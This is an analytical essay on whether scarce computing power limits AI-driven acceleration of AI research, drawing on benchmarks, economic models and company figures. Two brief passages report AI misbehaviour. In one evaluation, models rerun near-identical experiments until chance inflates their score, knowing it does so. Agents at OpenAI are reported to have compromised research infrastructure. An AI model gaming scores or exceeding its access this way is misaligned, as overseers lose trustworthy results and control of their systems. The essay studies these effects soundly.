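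With the extra thinking, the model often predicted a numerical result before a run and wrote down when it would stop the run. These habits are useful because models otherwise seem poor at stopping runs early. Claude Fable 5.1 usually cancelled runs only when the code had a bug. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts typically made one change at a time. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores vary by chance, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Skipping these checks saves computation, but a model may waste much more by building on an improvement that was due to chance.

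A researcher who could predict an experiment's result well enough wouldn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would not close 90 percent of it until late 2030. Experiments therefore still supply a lot of information that thinking can't, even in small, tidy problems.

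### Faster training code

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test on every model it releases. Each model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

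Code that a person can make 4 times faster within a working day is far from fully optimised, so the factor of 52 is better evidence of skill at optimisation than of the savings available to a laboratory. The comparison with people also goes only as far as a 4-fold speedup, and doesn't show how much faster an expert could make the code in a month. Companies already have strong reasons to optimise the code for their largest runs, so there is less room to improve it.

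The gain may be larger for unusual experiments. Researchers who try a new model design often start with slow code, because it is hard to justify spending a week tuning something that will probably fail. An agent that can tune the code in an hour makes the work easier to justify. It also makes comparisons fairer, since a good idea in slow code can lose to a worse one that engineers have optimised for years. However, repeatedly tuning the same code soon stops adding to either benefit, because the hardware limits how fast the code can run.

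### Whether small results hold at large scale

Testing at small scale could in principle save far more than a factor of two. Anthropic gave a team of Claude-powered agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings with one another. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97 percent.

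The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. Without a matching figure for the people, the comparison can't show who learned more per unit of computing power. It does show that plentiful AI labour can make great progress on a problem with a clear score and experiments that need little computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic puts into production, and small-scale findings save computing power only if they hold at full scale.

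*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that experiments on small models always show how much an improvement helps. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

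They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. Their models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352.

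A later rule for dividing computation between larger models and more data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They conclude that the most important improvements may look modest in small tests, and that some could do harm there. If so, a shortage of computing power would stop a laboratory from discovering such improvements as well as using them.

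Their method suggests a way around this. They inferred the Transformer's advantage at large scale from very small models, by measuring how its lead grew with size. If such extrapolation is reliable, a laboratory can detect an improvement that depends on scale by testing it at several small sizes, which needs far less computation than a full run. Otherwise, the factor of 352 is doubtful too. That figure depends heavily on the LSTM trend, and few people have tuned LSTMs at large sizes, so better settings might shrink the gap.

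The rule for dividing computation shows the risk of relying on trends alone. An influential earlier rule, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, also came from small models. It does about as well as the later rule at the sizes they tested but falls behind at larger sizes. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small scale of the experiments and partly to how the researchers had counted parameters and set up the training. Better thinking might have caught the faults in the method, but the researchers would still have needed some larger runs to check the rule.

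The kind of research probably determines whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. A change in low-level code gives the same results at any model size and can be checked with little computation, while a new model design may need tests at many sizes, including a final one near the size of the largest models. AI should therefore reduce the computation per finding most in the kinds of research that already need the least.

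### Inventing a method

Most of the gains so far have come from improving known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 solutions by where their ideas came from. Most adjusted an existing recipe or combined published parts, some changed one of the parts, and none contained a new part. The experts' solutions contained no new parts either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not reward it.

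*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times as many as in the other benchmark, and no internet access. They had to develop a new training technique as good as one that people had published after the models' training data ended. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

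GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. In a comparison at similar running times, the gain that counted was 15 percent. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Such runs use computing power without producing a finding, so they lower e. People would also need time to check the claims.

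Newer models that had probably been trained on the published paper still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reproducing the human method. Claude Fable 5.1 began to reproduce the method but stopped after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. If a model that already has the right method can't make it work with thousands of GPU-hours, choosing the right idea isn't the only obstacle.

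The standard was demanding, though, because people publish the methods that work, and many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also find nothing as good. A fair comparison of efficiency would include the failed projects. The evaluation also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. The result fits the other evidence that AI now saves computation when it improves a known method, but hasn't yet shown that it can find a new one with little computation.

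Choosing which problems deserve experiments at all may be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had judged, and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers would agree with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so we don't know how often the researchers were right.

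Anthropic tested models on smaller decisions, using 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 percent. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, these figures don't show that the models have better judgement in general. But avoiding a detour can make all the experiments along it unnecessary, so even an occasional better choice is valuable.

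### Three companies with equal computing power

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, describes three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of time and labour. They use a thought experiment because nobody has observed a company multiply its research labour while keeping the same chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
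|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix after rapid hiring | As good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a full year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes labour by at least as much as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up research at least tenfold, with a best guess of about twentyfold. Anyone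 who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster, has to explain why the two steps differ.

The CES function offers one possible explanation. Leaving quality aside, each step changes effective labour roughly 160-fold after Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for the difficulty of dividing work among more people. With a Cobb-Douglas function and a compute weight of 0.45, SlowCorp is 16 times slower and AutomatedCorp is 16 times faster, close to Greenblatt's guesses. Lowering the outer elasticity to 0.5 makes SlowCorp almost 90 times slower but AutomatedCorp only 2.2 times faster, so both intuitions can be correct. A speed-up of 20 from labour alone requires an elasticity of at least 0.79.

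Greenblatt uses wheat to consider this objection. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, while one with a hundred times the usual amount gains little. But AI research has remained useful as its computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. It would be a coincidence if more labour stopped helping at exactly today's mix of labour and chips. An imaginary species that thought 50 times more slowly than we do could make the same argument about its own researchers, and we could see that it was wrong.

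A commenter replied that the scarce input might be experiments near the size of the largest models. The number of such experiments hasn't grown ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. On this view, we can learn little from the past about what happens when labour outgrows experiments. The commenter doubted that anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models through endless experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, because such models are too weak to learn these skills. This is a stronger case for large experiments than the Transformer's growing lead, because researchers can't extrapolate a trend from small models that lack a skill entirely.

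Greenblatt answered that some discoveries from small models, including the Transformer, still work in large ones. A company could also aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. In one example, the final model uses about 1,000 times less training compute, a loss Greenblatt equates to slightly more than four years of algorithmic progress. That might be worthwhile if research became 20 times faster. However, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best algorithms lose part of their advantage in smaller models, the company would lose more than the reduction in compute alone implies.

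The drop from NormalCorp to SlowCorp also probably exaggerates the gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods offer no sensible way to use them. Another commenter pointed out that a field that had always had so many chips and so few people would have developed highly parallel training and automatic searches for good settings. SlowCorp looks hopeless partly because its methods were developed for a different ratio of chips to researchers, whereas AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt its methods.

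The thought experiment is mainly useful for narrowing the question to how much more a researcher learns from the same experiments after thinking for much longer about each one. One commenter tentatively expects the benefit to fall off quickly. The test with Claude Opus 5.0 is one of the few direct measurements, but its gain of 1.38 is too uncertain, and the test covers too little extra thinking, to show what 50 years of thought would do.

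### Many researchers at once

AutomatedCorp has faster researchers than NormalCorp and 50 times as many of them, but extra researchers help less than extra speed. One commenter suggested that a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied using the harshest penalty found in studies of such work, under which having 50 times as many workers is only as useful as having workers who are about five times faster (50^0.4 is 4.8). This penalty would not reduce the gain from thinking 50 times faster.

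In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks a constant penalty of this kind is still too optimistic, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Trammell instead limits useful research effort to whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work. Better tools can raise the second limit, but developing them is also research.

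In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research inputs, the model behaves like the standard ones. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

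Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and results instantly, so the number of researchers that can usefully work together may jump when AI replaces people. But the copies also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared blind spots are a serious weakness when experiments run on a fixed cluster, because a hundred agents that all propose the same run contribute no more than one.

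When each experiment depends on the results of the last, there is a separate limit on progress that neither extra agents nor extra chips can remove. If each run takes six days and researchers need another six to analyse it and plan the next, they can complete about 30 rounds a year. If AI does the analysis and planning instantly, they can complete about 60. If they can also learn as much from runs a tenth as long, they can complete about 600. Smaller experiments can therefore ease both this limit and the shortage of chips, if their results hold at full size.

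Trammell proposes measuring the limits on teamwork by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. The test would show when additional agents begin to duplicate work, and how much better coordination tools delay that point. However, a small model trains quickly, so agents could run many rounds of experiments in a day. The results would therefore be more optimistic than those from research whose runs last for weeks.

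## What figures from AI companies say about the bottleneck

During 2026, AI companies published figures on how AI affects their own research, which can be used to test the task-based models roughly. The figures cover the code researchers write, the benchmark scores of finished AI models and the impressions of staff. None of them directly measures the computing power bottleneck, so each requires further assumptions to serve as evidence about it.

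### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much finished code into the shared code base per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa worked out what this implies about researcher uplift. The factor of eight is the increase in the amount of code, M. It differs from the coding speed-up, g, because the share of time people spend coding changes when coding becomes faster.

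Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, roughly the median answer of the people Kwa asked, and that AI speeds up nothing else. The CES formula then gives

U = [0.5·g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

where U is researcher uplift and σ is the elasticity between coding and all other research work. Time spent on coding changes by a factor of (g/U)^(σ−1), so the amount of code changes by

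M = g·(g/U)^(σ−1)

With M at 8, each σ allows only one coding speed-up and one uplift.

| σ | Researcher uplift | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | impossible | |
| 0.3 | 2.56 | about 114 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 23.3 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 12.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 5.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.07 | 4.2 | 95% |

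Uplift hardly changes with whether code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code can't replace other work, extra code is worth little. But people would then spend less time coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only by coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, extra code is worth more, but people spend most of their time producing it, so the same eightfold increase implies a smaller speedup in coding.

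The cancellation is partly luck, because Anthropic's figure is close to e², or about 7.4. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of U is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is e².

The estimate depends much more on the share of researchers' time that coding used to take than on the elasticity. At σ = 1, uplift is 8 raised to the power of that share, which gives 2.3 if coding took 40 percent of the time and 1.9 if it took 30 percent. Knowing how Anthropic's researchers spent their time in 2023 would therefore improve an estimate from the same figure more than knowing the elasticity would.

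The code figure can be used to set a lower limit on σ. At σ = 0, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if code took no time, they could only go from spending half the day on other work to spending all of it. That would at most double their other work and the code they need, so code could not rise eightfold. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold rise would require people to code 114 times as fast and spend less than 4 percent of their time on it. If, as Kwa considers reasonable, coding is less than 23 times as fast and still takes more than 17 percent of the time, σ is at least 0.5.

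This is the inner elasticity of a nested model. A laboratory's staff could easily replace one kind of thinking with another and still be unable to replace chips with thinking.

### Longer code, less useful code

Kwa takes several objections seriously. The first is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 trial by METR, ten developers worked on some tasks with AI and some without. With AI, they added an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. Dividing by 1.83 lowers the growth in Anthropic's code to a factor of 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.1 at σ = 1.

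Longer code also weakens the lower bound on σ, though Kwa doesn't point this out. If the real increase is 4.4-fold, σ = 0.4 requires only a 12-fold coding speed-up and leaves 18 percent of the time for coding. Both are within the limits Kwa considers reasonable, so the bound falls from 0.5 to about 0.4.

Kwa replies that code per contributor had already reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, though the newer models aren't known for being much wordier. This is a fair point about the later growth, but, as Kwa concedes, it is weaker if people stop reading the code, because then nobody trims it.

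AI may also speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa built a second version of the model that separates the two. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times, and uplift is 2.49. Other plausible splits give an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after also correcting for longer code.

Kwa's examples of barely useful code from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and code to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that people rarely write such code more than 25 times as fast with AI, so it must be at least a twenty-fifth as valuable as the code they would otherwise write by hand, or they wouldn't bother. If all the code beyond the original amount were worth only that minimum, eight times as much code would count as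 only 1.28 times as much, and uplift would be 1.13.

Even that lower bound assumes people use their time well. Coding with agents may be more fun than the rest of the job, and then people will do too much of it. The inference depends on a link between the amount of code and its value, which this would break.

The uplift could also be higher, rising from 2.83 to 3.22 if AI makes everything except coding 1.3 times as fast. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Kwa's case against very low values of σ seems stronger than the case for 2.5, because the first requires only a large rise in useful code, while the second depends on how much of the code is useful.

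If the supply of chips is unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, or 1.55 times as fast with the same weights and an outer elasticity of 0.5. Both figures are below 2, so Kwa's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress, which also depends on computing power.

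### METR at Anthropic

For its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how fast the company's finished models improve. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

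The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks capabilities on well-specified tasks are probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

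The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the comparison would understate its progress.

The latest internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and he was among those surprised by the result. The internal models also make it hard to attribute the scores to a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who saw only the public models could explain the scores that way.

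METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a test of the task models would need. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so even the full version might not settle the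 question.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In the models, this finding is compatible with a strong compute bottleneck if Anthropic keeps adding chips quickly. Without METR's analysis, it is hard to tell whether the finding depends on those extra chips.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the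 models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR used Anthropic's data, the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate researcher uplift. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Each step depends on a different assumption.

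| Quantity | Cotra's estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities progress | 2 times as fast | METR's estimate is right, and AI caused most of the acceleration |
| Research speed | 2 to 3 | Training compute grows as before, so better algorithms must supply the whole increase |
| Researcher uplift at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 | Labour and experiment compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function, and experiment compute stays on trend |
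| Researcher uplift now | about 10 | Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner |

Inferring research speed from the rate of progress depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If algorithms supplied half, research must go three times as fast to double the overall rate, since 0.5·3 + 0.5·1 = 2. If they supplied two thirds, it must go 2.5 times as fast. Counting only the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI lowers these figures to 2.6 and 2.2. All four are within Cotra's range. The inference also assumes that each point on the index requires the same proportional improvement in algorithms or training compute, which becomes doubtful as models approach the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

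If labour and chips have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function and the supply of chips stays on trend, researcher uplift is the square of research speed, so a research speed of 2.5 requires an uplift of 6.25. With Greenblatt's weights, the same speed requires an uplift of 5.3.

The last step, from about 6 to about 10, is the least certain, and Cotra says that substantially more or less is plausible. The growth rates Tadepalli used for AI companies allow a rough check. In those, research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, experiment compute 3.7-fold and AI efficiency 2.5-fold. If those rates describe steady progress, research effort has to rise by about 1.2 percent for every 1 percent that the algorithms improve to keep them improving at the same rate. Sustaining a research speed of 2.5 then requires an uplift of 14 for three months, or 32 for six months.

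An uplift of 10 therefore fits these growth rates only if research has been this fast for less than two months. METR thinks AI became the main cause only after late 2025, and the speed may have built up gradually since then. But the difficulty of finding new ideas may also be rising more slowly than the growth rates imply, or Anthropic may have given its researchers more chips than the trend predicts.

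### How tight the bottleneck could be

Cotra uses one value for the elasticity between labour and compute. The calculation below extends the chain to other values, leaving out the last step, and gives the researcher uplift needed for each research speed. It again assumes equal weights and experiment compute that stays on trend.

| Outer elasticity | Research speed 2 | Research speed 2.5 | Research speed 3 |
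|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | unlimited labour | impossible | impossible |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 40 | impossible |
| 0.75 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 17 |
| 0.87 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

If compute and labour have equal weights, unlimited labour can multiply research speed by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. A 2.5-fold speedup is impossible if the elasticity is below about 0.57, however good the AI researchers are. With a compute weight of 0.6, which is also consistent with Anthropic's budget, the minimum elasticity is 0.64.

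If the reasoning up to that point is right, it rules out the near-zero elasticity that Whitfill and Wu estimated when they measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest models. It is easily compatible with their other estimate, in which labour and chips are strong substitutes.

The result is no more certain than METR's factor of 2. If progress is 1.3 times as fast and algorithms supplied half of past progress, research speed is 1.6 and an elasticity of 0.4 is enough. Better use of chips would also lower the minimum elasticity. If researchers learn 1.5 times as much from each chip-hour as the earlier trend would predict, an elasticity of 0.42 allows a research speed of 2.5. Such a gain may well have happened, given how fast models have improved at choosing experiments.

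Anthropic believed the bottleneck was fairly tight in the spring of 2026. In an internal survey that March, the median employee reported producing about four times as much with AI. The company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about 40x. With equal weights and Cotra's conversion to research speed, that corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.6 and 0.67. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objected that making researchers 40 times faster would do much more than double progress. Under the exponents Greenblatt uses, that speedup would make research 7.6 times as fast.

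METR's assessment favours Greenblatt, but only weakly. Suppose that uplift is now 12, as Anthropic's staff informally report, and that algorithms supplied half of past progress. Under Cobb-Douglas, research is then 3.5 times as fast and total progress 2.2 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.6, research is 2.2 times as fast and total progress 1.6 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures are 1.8 and 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised by any of these rates of progress, so even if the uplift of 12 is correct, it would not show whether a laboratory has nearly reached its ceiling or has no ceiling.

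### More chips as an alternative explanation

Cotra's argument assumes that experiment compute has stayed on trend. Tadepalli (2026) doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, since otherwise it can't test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

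If AI multiplies research labour by K and the company also multiplies experiment compute by K, research speed rises by a factor of K^0.55·K^0.45, which equals K. Labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by labour's 55 percent gives 44 percent as AI's share of the total acceleration.

The effect on researcher uplift is larger still. A research speed of 2.5 would need an uplift of only 2.5 instead of 6.25, and 2.5 is about what Kwa inferred from the code. That speed would also be possible at any elasticity, because labour and chips would have grown by the same factor. If Tadepalli is right, METR's assessment contains almost no information about how tight the compute bottleneck is.

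Anthropic's accounts only partly support this explanation. The share of the company's compute spending that went to research and development rose by a little over a tenth, from about 60 percent in 2025 to more than two thirds in the first half of 2026. Total compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, but experiment compute at AI companies had already been growing almost that fast. Experiments could have 2.5 times as many chips as the old trend implies only if growth in total compute sped up sharply or the share used for final training runs fell substantially. However, spending is a crude measure of chips, and the accounts don't separate experiments from other research.

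Extra chips may also have become more expensive. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, describes this as the argument's weak point. If each doubling of experiment compute costs more per chip than the last, the company should add chips more slowly than AI adds labour, and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. By Tadepalli's calculation, reaching METR's 80 percent would require the marginal cost to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term compute in the third quarter, but nothing suggests a rise that steep.

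The necessary uplift is probably between 2.5 and Cotra's 10, because experiment compute has likely grown somewhat faster than before. Quarterly figures for Anthropic's experiment compute would narrow this range more than another survey of its researchers would.

### What staff believe about their own speed

Cotra notes that an uplift of about 10 is surprisingly close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have been poor at judging how much AI speeds them up.

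METR tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025, described in its *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025). Experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects and could use AI on a random selection of tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers thought it had sped them up by about 20 percent. They therefore overestimated the speedup by a factor of about 1.4.

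The tools have improved greatly since then. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer data suggest that AI now speeds developers up. But the trial can no longer reliably measure by how much. Some developers decline to take part because they don't want to work without AI, and others run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is hard to define. The people who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up for a trial, which would bias the measured gain downwards.

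Dividing by 1.4 would lower the March survey's figure from 4 to 2.8 and the later one from 12 to 8.4. The first result matches Kwa's estimate almost exactly, but nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size. People who have used agents every day for a year may judge better than developers did in 2025, when they had little experience with agents, or they may judge worse because they remember less about working without them.

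Kwa's model gives another check. With equal time shares and σ = 1, uplift is the square root of the product of the increase in code and the speed-up in everything else. An uplift of 4 with eight times as much code means AI has made everything else twice as fast. An uplift of 12 requires a product of 144, for example 24 times as much code and a sixfold speed-up in everything else. The first combination is believable, but the second is harder to reconcile with laboratories where people still set priorities and judge results, although code output may have risen a lot since the spring.

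In its February risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey than the one that produced the figure of 4. METR (2026) reviewed this earlier survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was only 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and METR also criticised the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers.

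Under Greenblatt's stricter definition, a fourfold gain means that AI is as useful as making every researcher four times faster at all their work. Employees may instead have meant that they produce four times as much or do their current tasks four times faster, and both measures can be well above researcher uplift.

### OpenAI's measurements

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, the most detailed account of daily work. It reports what agents and researchers do but does not estimate research speed.

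Before June, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

In Tadepalli's model of AI labour, research labour can't exceed the sum of what people and AI do. So if an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's, uplift at OpenAI in August was at most 4.1. An uplift of 10 would require each agent-hour to be worth about three human hours. That is quite possible for writing code, which agents do very fast, but less plausible for monitoring a training run.

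In August, OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of agents grew, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. The two explanations are hard to separate without knowing how large the experiments were. AI may have eased the bottleneck if researchers ran more experiments per chip because each needed less computation, but not if they ran more only because they had more chips.

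OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs increased notably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the output, though a short plan can matter a great deal. This pattern is consistent with AI having taken over much of the work around experiments but little of the work of deciding which experiments to run.

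At OpenAI, agents seem to have almost completely removed one human bottleneck, the need for colleagues' help with technical problems. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical questions also fell, and OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel where people answer them.

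A security incident in July led to something close to an experiment on scarce chips. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on August 7 it further restricted work on its new Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

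Researchers had other uses for the chips almost immediately, as one would expect if experiments were waiting for a place on the cluster. This doesn't prove that computing power was the bottleneck, because the restrictions also left the Astra researchers with less to do. With people and chips free at the same time, the same shift could have happened in a laboratory where labour was the scarcer input. The figures also don't show whether the new experiments were as useful as the ones they replaced.

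### Whether people's time has moved

The Baumol effect should be visible in how researchers spend their time. In Kwa's table, coding falls from half of their time to 17 percent at σ = 0.5 but stays at half at σ = 1. This is the most direct prediction of the task models, and a company could test it by asking its researchers to record their time for a week.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such a comparison. OpenAI predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The company's breakdown by type of work covers agents' output and doesn't show how people spend the hours they save.

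There is some indirect evidence that people do more reviewing and directing. Anthropic has described human code review as a new bottleneck, and its employees reported more work monitoring their agents. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. So people now steer agents during some of the time they once spent writing code, but OpenAI doesn't report the total time spent on interventions, and a single one can last ten seconds or an afternoon.

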